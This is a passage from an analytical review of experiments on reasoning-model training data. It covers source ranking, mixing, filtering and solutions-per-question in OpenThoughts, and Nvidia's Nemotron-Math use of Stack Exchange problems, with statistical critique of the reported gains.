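Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer forums, and its forums ended up at both ends of the ranking:

| Source | Rank | All eight | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
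|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code golf | 1 of 27 | 38.8 | 25.3 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| Code review | 14 of 27 | 33.4 | 13.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 |
| Stack Overflow | 23 of 27 | 30.3 | 8.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| Physics | 1 of 14 | 34.3 | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |
| Biology | 12 of 14 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 39.6 | 34.8 |
| None (starting model) | – | 31.2 | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |

Code golfers compete to solve a puzzle in as few characters as possible, so a typical question states a complete task with a checkable result. Questions on Stack Overflow, the network's general programming forum, are often about a bug in someone's own project and may have no single right answer. This difference could explain the gap between the two forums, but Guha and colleagues did not test that explanation.

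The low biology score probably has more to do with the subject than with the forum. Guha and colleagues also had a language model write physics and biology questions from scratch. Training on the physics questions gave a score of 30.9%, and training on the biology questions gave 25.0%. Physics therefore gave higher scores than biology for both sources, and the forum's biology questions did as well as the synthetic ones. Many biology questions test recall more than step-by-step reasoning, and JEEBench contains no biology.

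Synthetic questions did about as well as human ones overall. Models trained on the top-ranked mathematics source, a set of synthetic problems, scored 58.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for those trained on NuminaMath, a collection of human-written contest problems. The third-best programming source was also fully synthetic. None of the mathematics sources was identified as a Stack Exchange forum, a gap that Nvidia's Nemotron-Math project later filled.

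### Mixing the best sources

For the mixing experiment, Guha and colleagues ranked the sources by average score and combined the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 in equal shares. The total stayed at 31,600, so a mixture of 16 had 1,975 questions from each. The programming mixtures gave these scores, in percent:

| Programming sources | All eight | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
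| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 51.9 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 39.1 |

Scores fell as the mixture grew beyond two sources, including scores on the mathematics and science benchmarks, which are out-of-distribution for programming questions. Guha and colleagues concluded that the quality of the sources matters more than the variety gained by mixing them, and used only one or two sources per subject in their final dataset.

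Small differences in these scores are unreliable. Code golf questions alone gave an average of 38.8% in the first experiment and 39.9% in this one. The best mathematics source gave 38.1%, then 37.6%, then 35.2% as the baseline for a later experiment. These repeats suggest a standard deviation of about one point between runs, larger than the published standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6. The advantage of two programming sources over one could therefore be chance, but the drop of almost five points from 2 sources to 16 is less likely to be.

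It would still be a mistake to conclude that variety hurts. Guha and colleagues added sources in order of rank, so every increase in variety also brought in worse questions. A rough check is to compare each mixture with the average score of its ingredients when used alone:

$$\bar{s}_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the student trained only on the source ranked $i$. If variety made no difference, the mixture of $N$ sources should score roughly $\bar{s}_N$. Calculated from the published scores, the comparison is:

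| Sources | Programming: expected | Mixed | Mathematics: expected | Mixed | Science: expected | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 35.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

(With only 14 science sources, the last science row can mix 14 at most.)

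The expected and actual scores both fall by 3.5 points when the number of programming sources rises from 1 to 16, so falling quality is enough to explain the decline. The same holds for mathematics and science, where the 16 sources used separately averaged 49.3% and 40.5%, close to the mixture's 50.1% and 39.1%.

The mathematics mixtures scored up to 3.5 points lower than the sources they combined, so mixing mathematics sources may have done some harm. But the loss was largest with two sources and almost disappeared with eight, which would be unexpected if variety were the cause. On the science benchmarks, the mathematics mixtures stayed between 41% and 43%.

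The check is only approximate, because the first few thousand questions from a good source probably help more than the last few thousand. A mixture can therefore do better than the average result from its sources even if variety itself adds nothing.

Mixing experiments in other fields have similar problems. *HoneyBee* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, found that no mixture of sources beat the best single source. That is a demanding comparison, because a mixture has to include weaker sources. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, found that a mixture of all three sources beat the best single source by 1.7, 3.2 and 5.6 points on three benchmarks, though some pairs did worse than one of their members alone. The mixtures also differed in size, so the gain from mixing all three may come partly from having more data.

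### Separating variety from quality

A better experiment would mix sources that are equally good on their own. In the OpenThoughts ranking, for example, the five programming sources ranked 6 to 10 scored between 35.0% and 35.4%. They include exercises in many programming languages, questions that people asked ChatGPT, and synthetic problems. Researchers could train one student on each source and several on an equal mixture of all five, with the same teacher and the same number of examples. If the mixture consistently did better, that would be hard to attribute to better questions.

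If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, comparing five students trained on a single source with five trained on a mixture would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference, enough to detect an effect of about 1.3 points. The cost would be modest, since Guha and colleagues paid roughly $300 for the teacher's answers to each set of 31,600 questions. The sources should match in trace length and difficulty, because two sources can reach the same average for different reasons.

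Sources with equal average results can also have complementary strengths. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), which trains with RL, chooses tasks to mix in two ways. One takes the tasks with the best overall results, as Guha and colleagues did with sources. The other takes the best tasks for each skill and merges the lists, so a task with a mediocre average can still be included if it is the best for one skill.

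The existing experiment closest to the one proposed here draws all its data from a single generator. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions. They drew subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples that differed in variety, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each. Including similar experiments on another language task, they trained more than 300 models.

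They measured variety by how each example would change a model. A small proxy model reads example $i$, and the researchers compute its gradient $g_i$, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's parameters, scaled to length 1. For a dataset of $n$ examples, they form the matrix $K$ and calculate the score, which they call G-Vendi:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{n}, \qquad \text{G-Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

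The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, which show how the examples divide among independent directions. If every example pushes the model in the same direction, the score is 1. If half push in one direction and half in an unrelated one, the score is 2. If that split is 90% to 10%, the score is about 1.4. The score therefore acts as a count of the different directions in which a dataset pushes the model, with rare directions counting for less.

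For sets of 100,000 mathematics examples, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on seven unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for a measure based on the meaning of the text. A varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000 on these benchmarks. Size mattered more than variety on problems like those used to seed the data.

Jung and colleagues also built two datasets to test which kind of variety helps. *DiverseReason* used 10,000 example problems but only 100 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that give a problem its setting. *DiversePersona* used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so it had more varied topics and wording but fewer patterns of reasoning. With 10,000 training examples from each, relative scores on unseen benchmarks were 54.8 for *DiverseReason* and 38.2 for *DiversePersona*, so changing the setting while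 keeping the same calculation evidently adds little.

This is the best evidence here that variety itself can help, but subsets from one generator can still differ in quality, since the more varied ones may also contain harder problems. The solutions in these experiments were not long reasoning traces, and the unseen benchmarks were all mathematics, such as college entrance questions. A narrow subset of one generator's output may also be much less varied than any real collection. If so, the results could show that very repetitive data does harm without implying that a broad dataset needs another source.

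*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) varied the number of distinct questions while keeping the total number of attempts at 64,000. The training sets ranged from 500 questions with 128 attempts at each to 16,000 questions with four attempts at each. Qwen3-4B generated the attempts with its thinking mode off, and a filter removed the wrong ones. The students' average benchmark scores were almost identical. Using one teacher and a fixed total of attempts removes two of the problems with the OpenThoughts mixtures. But the students with fewer questions saw more solutions to each, so variety in solutions may have made up for the missing variety in questions.

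### Harder questions from the same source

Filtering questions within a source is another way to change quality and variety. Guha and colleagues tested about a dozen filters in each subject, keeping the training set at 31,600 examples. In one, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each question and they kept the hardest. In another, a model answered each question and they kept those with the longest responses. The table compares the filters they chose with random selection, in percent:

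| Questions | Selection | All eight | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Random | 39.7 | 28.6 | 50.2 | 40.5 |
| Programming | Hardest | 43.0 | 27.7 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics | Random | 35.2 | 8.1 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics | Longest responses | 41.9 | 13.4 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Science | Random | 33.8 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 44.6 |
| Science | Longest responses | 35.9 | 7.3 | 54.4 | 50.9 |

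Choosing harder programming questions raised mathematics and science scores by about 6 points each but did not improve programming scores. Hard questions probably lead the teacher to write longer traces, with more of the checking and backtracking that seemed to carry over to science in Ren and colleagues' Countdown experiment.

Some filters were more reliable than others. Selecting mathematics questions by rated difficulty gave 35.5%, no better than random. Selecting them by the length of GPT-4o-mini's responses gave 6.8%, which is so low that it may reflect a fault in that dataset or its training. The same method with GPT-4.1-mini gave the best result.

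Filtering can also lower accuracy. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 583,000 traces to train a model that reads images and text. The model averaged 55.2% on three benchmarks of visual mathematics. Removing very short examples lowered this to 54.2%, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3%. The researchers attribute the losses to less varied answers. But these filters also shrank the dataset, whereas Guha and colleagues topped theirs up to a fixed size, so the losses may simply come from having less data.

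The same project added mathematics data with and without images, which raised the average from 55.2% to 56.3%. This is weak evidence for mixing subjects, because the benchmarks were mathematical and the extra data enlarged the training set by half.

### Questions from many subjects

The OpenThoughts experiments mixed sources within one subject at a time, while two studies from Meta tested questions that cover many subjects. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model find web documents that contain substantial reasoning and write a new question from each. This produced 2.8 million questions in fields including physics, economics and law.

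They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Base on these questions and on two older collections. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains only mathematics, while WebInstruct takes questions in several subjects from the web. The scores, in percent, were:

| Training data | Examples | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 500,000 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| WebInstruct | 500,000 | 9.6 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
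| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 43.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2.8 million | 59.3 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| WebInstruct | 2.8 million | 14.5 | 26.1 | 37.5 |
| NaturalReasoning | 2.8 million | 55.6 | 30.1 | 46.7 |

More mathematics data kept improving the MATH score but not the MMLU-Pro score, and the student trained on mathematics stayed near chance on GPQA. The student trained on NaturalReasoning scored about 4 points lower on MATH but almost 15 points higher on MMLU-Pro. WebInstruct also covers many subjects, but the student trained on it did worse on nearly every test, so broad coverage alone was not enough.

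Different models also wrote the answers in the three collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. None of these models produced the long traces of a reasoning model like R1, and results with long traces could differ.

In the OpenThoughts ranking, NaturalReasoning with answers from R1 came 12th of the 22 mathematics sources. It averaged 43.9% on the science benchmarks, close to the top source's 45.6%. It ranked low because of its scores on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, which make up six of the eight, so a ranking based mostly on science would have placed it higher.

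Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, had R1 answer the NaturalReasoning questions and then tested several ways of choosing which traces to train on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 examples chosen by each method. The questions and teacher were fixed, so the students differed mainly in which examples they were trained on. SuperGPQA, the last benchmark in the table, covers 285 graduate disciplines.

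| Selection | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| Equal numbers from each topic | 32.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 25.4 |
| Equal numbers from clusters of similar questions | 39.4 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 27.2 |
| Traces with more reasoning strategies | 38.8 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 28.8 |
| Questions on which two models disagree | 39.7 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 29.7 |
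| Questions similar to those in LIMO | 35.3 | 64.7 | 57.6 | 27.7 |

Sampling equally across topics gave lower scores than sampling at random on every benchmark. The 3.4-point loss on SuperGPQA is far too large to be explained by which test questions were used, since that benchmark has more than 26,000. But equal sampling gives fields such as military science and literature the same weight as science, and questions in those fields may need less of the reasoning that the benchmarks test. This comparison again changes the quality of the questions along with their variety.

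Training on the questions that resemble LIMO's contest problems produced the opposite pattern, raising the MATH500 score by 3.4 points and lowering the GPQA Diamond score by 2.3. The MATH500 gain is modest, and the GPQA loss is small for such a short test, but one would expect both changes from narrower data.

Selecting traces by reasoning strategy did slightly better than selecting them at random. A language model labelled the strategies in each trace, such as checking a result or backtracking, and Li and colleagues favoured traces with five to eight strategies. They conclude that variety in reasoning matters more than variety in questions. However, their method selects for variety within each trace, not for differences between traces, so a thousand traces that all use the same six strategies would pass the filter.

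These advantages shrank with more data. With 500,000 examples, selection by strategy scored 48.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48.3% for random selection, though it kept a lead of 3 points on MATH500. For a Qwen student of similar size, the two methods were within half a point of each other on all four benchmarks.

The source of the questions still mattered at that scale. The Qwen student scored 62.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, after training on 500,000 random NaturalThoughts examples, and 59.1% after training on all 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples. On MATH500, it scored 83.1% with NaturalThoughts and 91.2% with OpenThoughts3. NaturalThoughts has broad questions and OpenThoughts3 is mostly mathematics, so the student did better on the test that more closely matched its training questions. The two datasets also came from different teachers, so the questions don't account for all of the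 difference.

### Transfer when the target subject is already in the data

Most of these experiments measure transfer to a subject missing from the training data. Developers usually include the subjects they care about, so they may not need this transfer. Guha and colleagues tested it with two sets of programming traces, one that kept the longest responses to each question and one that kept the shortest. Models trained on these sets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA Diamond, although neither set contained science questions.

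They then combined each set with the same 31,000 science traces:

| Training data | GPQA Diamond | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 48.8 | 48.7 | 21.8 | 6.3 |
| Programming, longest answers | 47.3 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Programming, shortest answers | 36.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| Science and programming, longest answers | 52.7 | 50.4 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Science and programming, shortest answers | 52.7 | 51.1 | 20.7 | 14.6 |

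The gap of almost 11 points on GPQA Diamond disappeared. One explanation is that a student learns much the same thing from the longer programming traces as from the science traces, such as how to reason at length about an unfamiliar question. A student that had already learned this from science traces would gain nothing more from the programming traces.

Part of the original gap may have been luck. Guha and colleagues picked these two sets because they had the best and worst science results among the programming sets, and picking extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. On JEEBench the two sets were only 2.3 points apart. GPQA Diamond is also small enough that the sets could really differ by several points despite tying at 52.7%.

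Both mixtures beat the science traces alone by 3.9 points on GPQA Diamond, but they also contained twice as many examples. Adding science data cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half but barely changed their scores on CodeElo, another programming benchmark. A loss of programming skill should have affected both, so a problem with the format of the answers seems a more likely cause of the drop.

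The result also raises the question of whether the choices behind the OpenThoughts recipe hold for mixed data. Guha and colleagues chose each step by its average score across all three subjects while training on one subject at a time, but their final dataset combines 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 programming examples and 100,000 science examples. The difficulty filter for programming questions was chosen entirely because of gains in mathematics and science. Those gains may have added little once the dataset included mathematics and science questions, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such transfer persists when subjects are mixed.

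## The experiment that added informal questions from Stack Exchange

In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested training on problems from Stack Exchange's mathematics forums, which the OpenThoughts ranking did not include. Their training set contained 347,000 problems. About 85,000 came from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a forum for contest problems. The other 262,000 came from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, where more of the problems are at college or research level.

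The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. It attempted each problem eight times at each setting without tools, and eight more times with access to Python. After filtering, 7.5 million traces remained, 2.1 million for AoPS problems and 5.4 million for Stack Exchange problems.

### Turning forum posts into checkable problems

Nvidia explains in *Dataset construction* that a language model first picks out the explicit problem statements in forum threads. It then drops requests for proofs, multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and anything that depends on missing context. It looks in the replies for a final answer to each remaining problem. A last check removes problems that overlap with public benchmarks.

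Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) developed these steps for an earlier dataset, described in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, and their prompts include examples of questions to reject. One is "Is there a quick way to multiply 59 and 61?", which asks for a method, such as rewriting the product as 60² − 1, and so has no single answer to check. The filters also remove questions about what a notation means. Both kinds are among the most informal questions on any forum, so filtering them out removes some of the variety that Du and colleagues wanted to add.

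To see what informal wording involves, compare a contest problem from the dataset, slightly shortened, with an invented forum post about the same mathematics:

- Contest problem: The altitude of a cone is q times the radius of its circumscribed sphere. Find the ratio of their volumes.
- Forum post: I'm trying to fit a cone inside a ball so that the tip and the edge of the base touch it. If I know how tall the cone is, how do I work out how much of the ball it fills? My formula goes negative for tall cones and I can't see why.

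The answer to both is q²(2 − q)/4. It turns negative when q is more than 2, because a cone taller than the ball's diameter cannot fit inside. Someone answering the post has to name the quantities first and see that the formula may be right even though it gives negative values.

Extracting a question from a post could make it resemble a contest problem. Nvidia writes on the page for the dataset, *Nemotron Math v2*, that the developers "do not use raw posts directly". Du and colleagues didn't measure how informal the questions remained after extraction.

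They used the teacher's 16 high-effort attempts to check each answer taken from a forum. They kept the answer if at least one attempt agreed with it. If none did, or if the thread had no answer, they used the most common answer among the attempts. For one AoPS problem, the extracted answer was a triangle with angles of 100°, 40° and 10°, which add up to only 150°. They replaced it with the most common answer, 100°, 60° and 20°, which is correct. But if the teacher makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake can become the reference answer. This risk is probably greatest for research-level questions with no answer in the thread.

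Du and colleagues also dropped problems that the teacher solved in more than 80% of its low-effort attempts. This cut the AoPS problems from 175,000 to 85,000 and the Stack Exchange problems from 651,000 to 262,000. The cone problem stayed in because the teacher solved it in only 6 of 16 low-effort attempts. Finally, they discarded every trace that did not reach the reference answer.

### Replacing half of the contest examples

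The experiment compares two training sets of equal size. The first contains every AoPS example, each consisting of a problem and one trace. For the second, Du and colleagues replaced a random half of those examples with Stack Exchange ones. The project also compared teachers, but gpt-oss-120b wrote all the traces in this experiment. The students were Qwen3 models, which could reason at length before this training.

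Each set includes traces at all three effort levels, with and without Python, so the researchers could test each student in six settings. They used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 196 HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025. The fourth test, HLE-Math, consists of 976 text-only mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The students made 16 attempts at each contest problem and four at each HLE-Math question. Each entry gives pass@1 in percent, first for AoPS only and then for the mixture:

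| Setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | HLE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no tools | 86.88 → 90.00 | 83.96 → 86.40 | 70.06 → 71.40 | 12.22 → 13.60 |
| High effort, Python | 92.67 → 94.58 | 94.89 → 97.29 | 81.53 → 81.76 | 22.54 → 24.67 |
| Medium effort, no tools | 61.88 → 71.88 | 71.04 → 67.71 | 52.04 → 55.84 | 7.22 → 8.58 |
| Medium effort, Python | 79.11 → 83.12 | 84.89 → 84.17 | 72.72 → 73.41 | 13.40 → 15.22 |
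| Low effort, no tools | 51.25 → 52.50 | 41.25 → 45.00 | 31.44 → 33.64 | 3.92 → 4.10 |
| Low effort, Python | 66.00 → 66.67 | 63.11 → 63.75 | 58.16 → 58.80 | 7.91 → 7.99 |

Replacing half of the contest examples did not noticeably harm contest results. Of the 18 contest scores, 16 rose. Both exceptions were on AIME 2025 at medium effort. The larger fall, without tools, was 3.3 points, or one problem. In the same setting, the AIME 2024 score rose by 10 points, or three problems. Because these two scores moved in opposite directions, neither change means much.

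All six HLE-Math scores rose, by 1.2 points on average. The average gain on HMMT was slightly larger, at 1.5 points. *Nemotron-Math* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) states in its abstract that the Stack Exchange data "substantially improves robustness and generalization, especially on HLE-Math", but the HLE-Math gain was larger only relative to the starting scores. At high effort without tools, the HLE-Math score rose by 11% of its starting value and the HMMT score by 2%.

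### How much of the gain could be chance

A gain of 1.38 points on 976 questions amounts to about 13 more questions solved. If the two students had taken separate sets of questions, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the gain would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1222 \times 0.8778 + 0.1360 \times 0.8640}{976}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the students' scores and $n$ is the number of questions. The same calculation for every setting gives:

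| Setting | Gain on HLE-Math (points) | Equivalent in questions | Standard error, unpaired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no tools | 1.38 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| High effort, Python | 2.13 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| Medium effort, no tools | 1.36 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Medium effort, Python | 1.82 | 17.8 | 1.6 |
| Low effort, no tools | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Low effort, Python | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

By this measure, no gain is much larger than one standard error, so none is significant. But the measure is too pessimistic, because it ignores the pairing of the students' results and the four attempts at each question. The paired standard error is

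$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the students' success rates on question $i$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference. For the gain of 1.38 points to reach two standard errors, the sum has to be below about 45. If each student always solved or always failed a given question, the two could disagree on at most 45 questions. They would disagree on about 220 if their successes were unrelated. Smaller differences count for much less. A question that one student solves once in four attempts and the other solves twice adds only 1/16 to the sum. The gain could therefore be significant, but Du and colleagues would have to publish results for each question to settle it.

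The paper reports that HLE-Math scores varied by less than 1% between repeated runs of the same model. If that means a standard deviation of at most one point, then run-to-run variation gives the difference between two four-run averages a standard error of at most 0.7 points. The gains at medium and high effort are about two to three times that, so these two students probably do differ a little on these particular questions.

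That doesn't show that the Stack Exchange data caused the difference, because Du and colleagues report only one student for each dataset. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about one point, as they seemed to in the OpenThoughts experiments, the difference between two students trained on identical data would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. HLE-Math scores may vary less, because they are low, but only repeated training would show whether they do.

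The six settings don't solve this problem, because they all test the same two students on the same questions. If the second student happened to turn out slightly better, it would tend to score higher in every setting. If the swap had no effect, all six scores would rise one time in 64 if the settings were independent, and half the time if they always moved together. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate training runs would be.

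The HLE-Math results also contain an apparent reporting error. Pass@1 and maj@4 are identical to two decimal places in all 12 cases, although the two measures usually differ by several points on the contests. All 12 figures match a whole number of correct attempts out of 3,904 (976 questions times four), as pass@1 should. The paper most likely prints pass@1 twice and omits the majority-vote result. If so, the comparison above is unaffected, but readers can't tell whether the gain would hold under majority voting.

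### What else changed with the wording

Du and colleagues attribute the HLE-Math gain to the wording and style of the Stack Exchange questions. They describe HLE-Math as community-driven, with varied language and less formal reasoning, and so closer to Stack Exchange than to AoPS. If that is right, the swap made the training data more like the test, and a better score would reflect practice on similar questions rather than an improved ability to cope with unfamiliar ones, which is what "robustness" and "generalization" suggest. In Li and colleagues' NaturalThoughts experiments, too, students did better on whichever test more closely matched their training questions.

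Subject matter may also explain the resemblance better than informal wording does. Specialists wrote the HLE questions for an exam, so there is no obvious reason for them to read like forum posts. The AoPS problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics at contest level, while the Stack Exchange ones include more college and research topics. However the questions were worded, traces on those topics could teach the student theorems that HLE-Math requires, or help it recall ones it had already learned.

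The mixed set probably also had more distinct problems, with over 300,000 compared with 85,000 in the AoPS-only set, and far fewer traces for each. Each AoPS problem has about 25 traces, so removing half of the examples at random leaves nearly every problem in the set. The million or so Stack Exchange examples that replaced them, if also chosen at random, would cover most of the 262,000 Stack Exchange problems. This difference may not matter much, since *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found almost no effect from varying the number of questions with the total number of attempts fixed, but that experiment used at most 16,000 questions.

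Stack Exchange traces are also shorter, so the mixed set had less text for the same number of examples. The share longer than 16,000 tokens is 7%, compared with 18% for AoPS traces. The AoPS figure corrects an apparent typo in the paper's table of trace lengths, which lists 175,000 AoPS traces of up to 16,000 tokens, although its other totals imply about 1.75 million. Shorter traces can help a student model that would otherwise run out of tokens, as some of Ren and colleagues' smaller models did. That probably doesn't explain the result here, because Du and colleagues allowed 120,000 tokens per response.

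The Stack Exchange problems were not necessarily easier, even though their traces were shorter. At low effort without tools, the teacher reached the reference answer in about 28% of its attempts on AoPS problems and 30% on Stack Exchange ones. At high effort, those figures rose to about 64% and 52%. More thinking helped less on Stack Exchange, perhaps because the problems depend more on knowing a particular result or because more of their reference answers are wrong or ambiguous.

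Contamination is another possibility, because HLE's question writers may have drawn on results already discussed on MathOverflow. Nvidia uses a language model to look for close matches with benchmark questions, but this check could miss a heavily reworked version.

Du and colleagues also compare their student with an early version of Nemotron 3 Nano, another Nvidia model, which was trained only on the high-effort part of the dataset. It did about as well as their student on the contests but worse on HLE-Math, scoring 10.96% without tools and 10.32% with Python. They attribute the gap to their student's training on the full dataset, including the Stack Exchange questions. However, the student trained only on AoPS problems also beat the Nano model on HLE-Math, scoring 12.22% without tools and 22.54% with Python, so most of the gap must have another cause. The high-effort part also contains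 2.2 million Stack Exchange traces, so the Nano model may have trained on such questions too.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would use the two existing students. Researchers could rewrite the HMMT problems as forum posts, as was done with the cone problem above, and give both versions to both students. If the mixed student loses less accuracy on the informal versions, its training has made it more robust to wording. If both lose the same amount, the HLE-Math gain probably came from something else. Mathematicians would have to check that each rewrite kept the original answer, since faulty rewrites may have distorted some of the results in Ishraq and colleagues' study.

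Finding the cause of the gain requires new training runs. A language model could write a formal and an informal version of every AoPS problem and every Stack Exchange problem, giving four training sets:

| | Formal wording | Informal wording |
|---|---|---|
| AoPS problems | Contest topics, contest wording | Contest topics, forum wording |
| Stack Exchange problems | College topics, contest wording | College topics, forum wording |

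Comparing the columns would show the effect of wording, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the problems. Each set should have the same number of problems, traces per problem and total tokens. The teacher should solve each problem once, from the formal version, and both versions should use that trace, because the informal wording might lead the teacher to reason differently.

To test the effect of the number of problems separately, researchers could replace half of the AoPS problems instead of half of the examples. A set with 42,500 problems from each source and all their traces would contain as many distinct problems as the AoPS-only set. If the gain disappeared, the larger number of problems would be the likely cause of the original gain. All these comparisons would require training several student models on each dataset, because the effect is about as large as the variation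 that separate training runs might produce.

### Later use in Nvidia's models

Nvidia has continued to train on these questions. For the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it also used proof questions, which Nemotron-Math excludes. It took 580,000 theorems from AoPS, Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow and had a language model translate them into Lean. A computer can check proofs written in this language, so proof questions can still provide verifiable training data. Another model then searched for proofs, and the final training set had 300,000 examples.

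*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained on problems from Nemotron-Math and an earlier Nvidia collection, with new answers by two DeepSeek models. The training used 1.8 million examples with Python and 1.9 million without. Nvidia reused this data for the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Neither paper's account of the training data compares results with and without the Stack Exchange questions, so the reuse shows that Nvidia considers the collection useful but doesn't replicate the experiment.

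Nvidia later returned to the AoPS contest forum to train a model specialised in olympiad proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on proofs, and evaluations of proofs, for about 15,800 difficult AoPS problems. They combined this model with the original and a third version trained by RL. The combined system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

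## Experiments that vary the number and variety of solutions per question

Good questions are scarce, but a teacher model can generate as many solutions to each one as a developer will pay for. If many solutions to a few questions worked as well as one solution to each of many questions, developers could build large datasets without finding new problems.

For the same amount of training, a student model could train on one trace eight times (repetition), on eight different traces for the same question once each (solution diversity), or on one trace for each of eight different questions (question diversity). The question about fractions whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20! could be used in all three cases. Most experiments compare only two of these options.

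### One, four or sixteen answers per question

Guha and colleagues trained students on 1, 4 or 16 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each question. The training set always had 31,600 examples, so students with 16 answers per question saw about 2,000 questions. They combined each setting with three ways of handling duplicate questions: keeping them all, removing exact copies, or removing both exact copies and close matches ("fuzzy" deduplication). The table gives average percentage scores on their eight benchmarks. A dash marks a combination with no published score.

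| Questions | Duplicates removed | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 38.3 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Exact | 41.7 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics | Fuzzy | 37.4 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| Programming | None | 39.8 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Programming | Exact | – | 41.3 | 40.6 |
| Programming | Fuzzy | – | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Science | None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Science | Exact | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
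| Science | Fuzzy | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Going from 1 answer per question to 16, with one-sixteenth as many questions, lowered the average mathematics score by 1.6 points and raised the average science score by 1.1. If separate runs vary by about a point, as they seemed to in the project's other experiments, neither change is clearly more than chance. Using fewer questions therefore did little harm.

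Deduplication had no consistent effect either. Removing exact copies seemed to help with mathematics questions, but fuzzy deduplication, which leaves an even more varied set, did no better than keeping every duplicate.

The programming results are weak evidence that more answers per question improve transfer. Students trained on programming averaged 39.9%, 43.1% and 45.3% on the science benchmarks with 1, 4 and 16 answers per question. But the 39.9% comes from a single run, and students trained on mathematics showed no such rise (46.3%, 46.5% and 44.9%).

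Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers per question for all subjects, mainly because it let them make a bigger dataset from the same questions. The final 1.2 million examples therefore cover only about 75,000 questions. For mathematics, 16 answers per question was the second-best option in the table, after a single answer with exact copies removed.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found that using 500 questions instead of 16,000 had almost no effect, which supports the same conclusion for mathematics. The experiment used four base models, but all five benchmarks were mathematical, so it doesn't test transfer to other subjects.

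### Adding questions or adding answers

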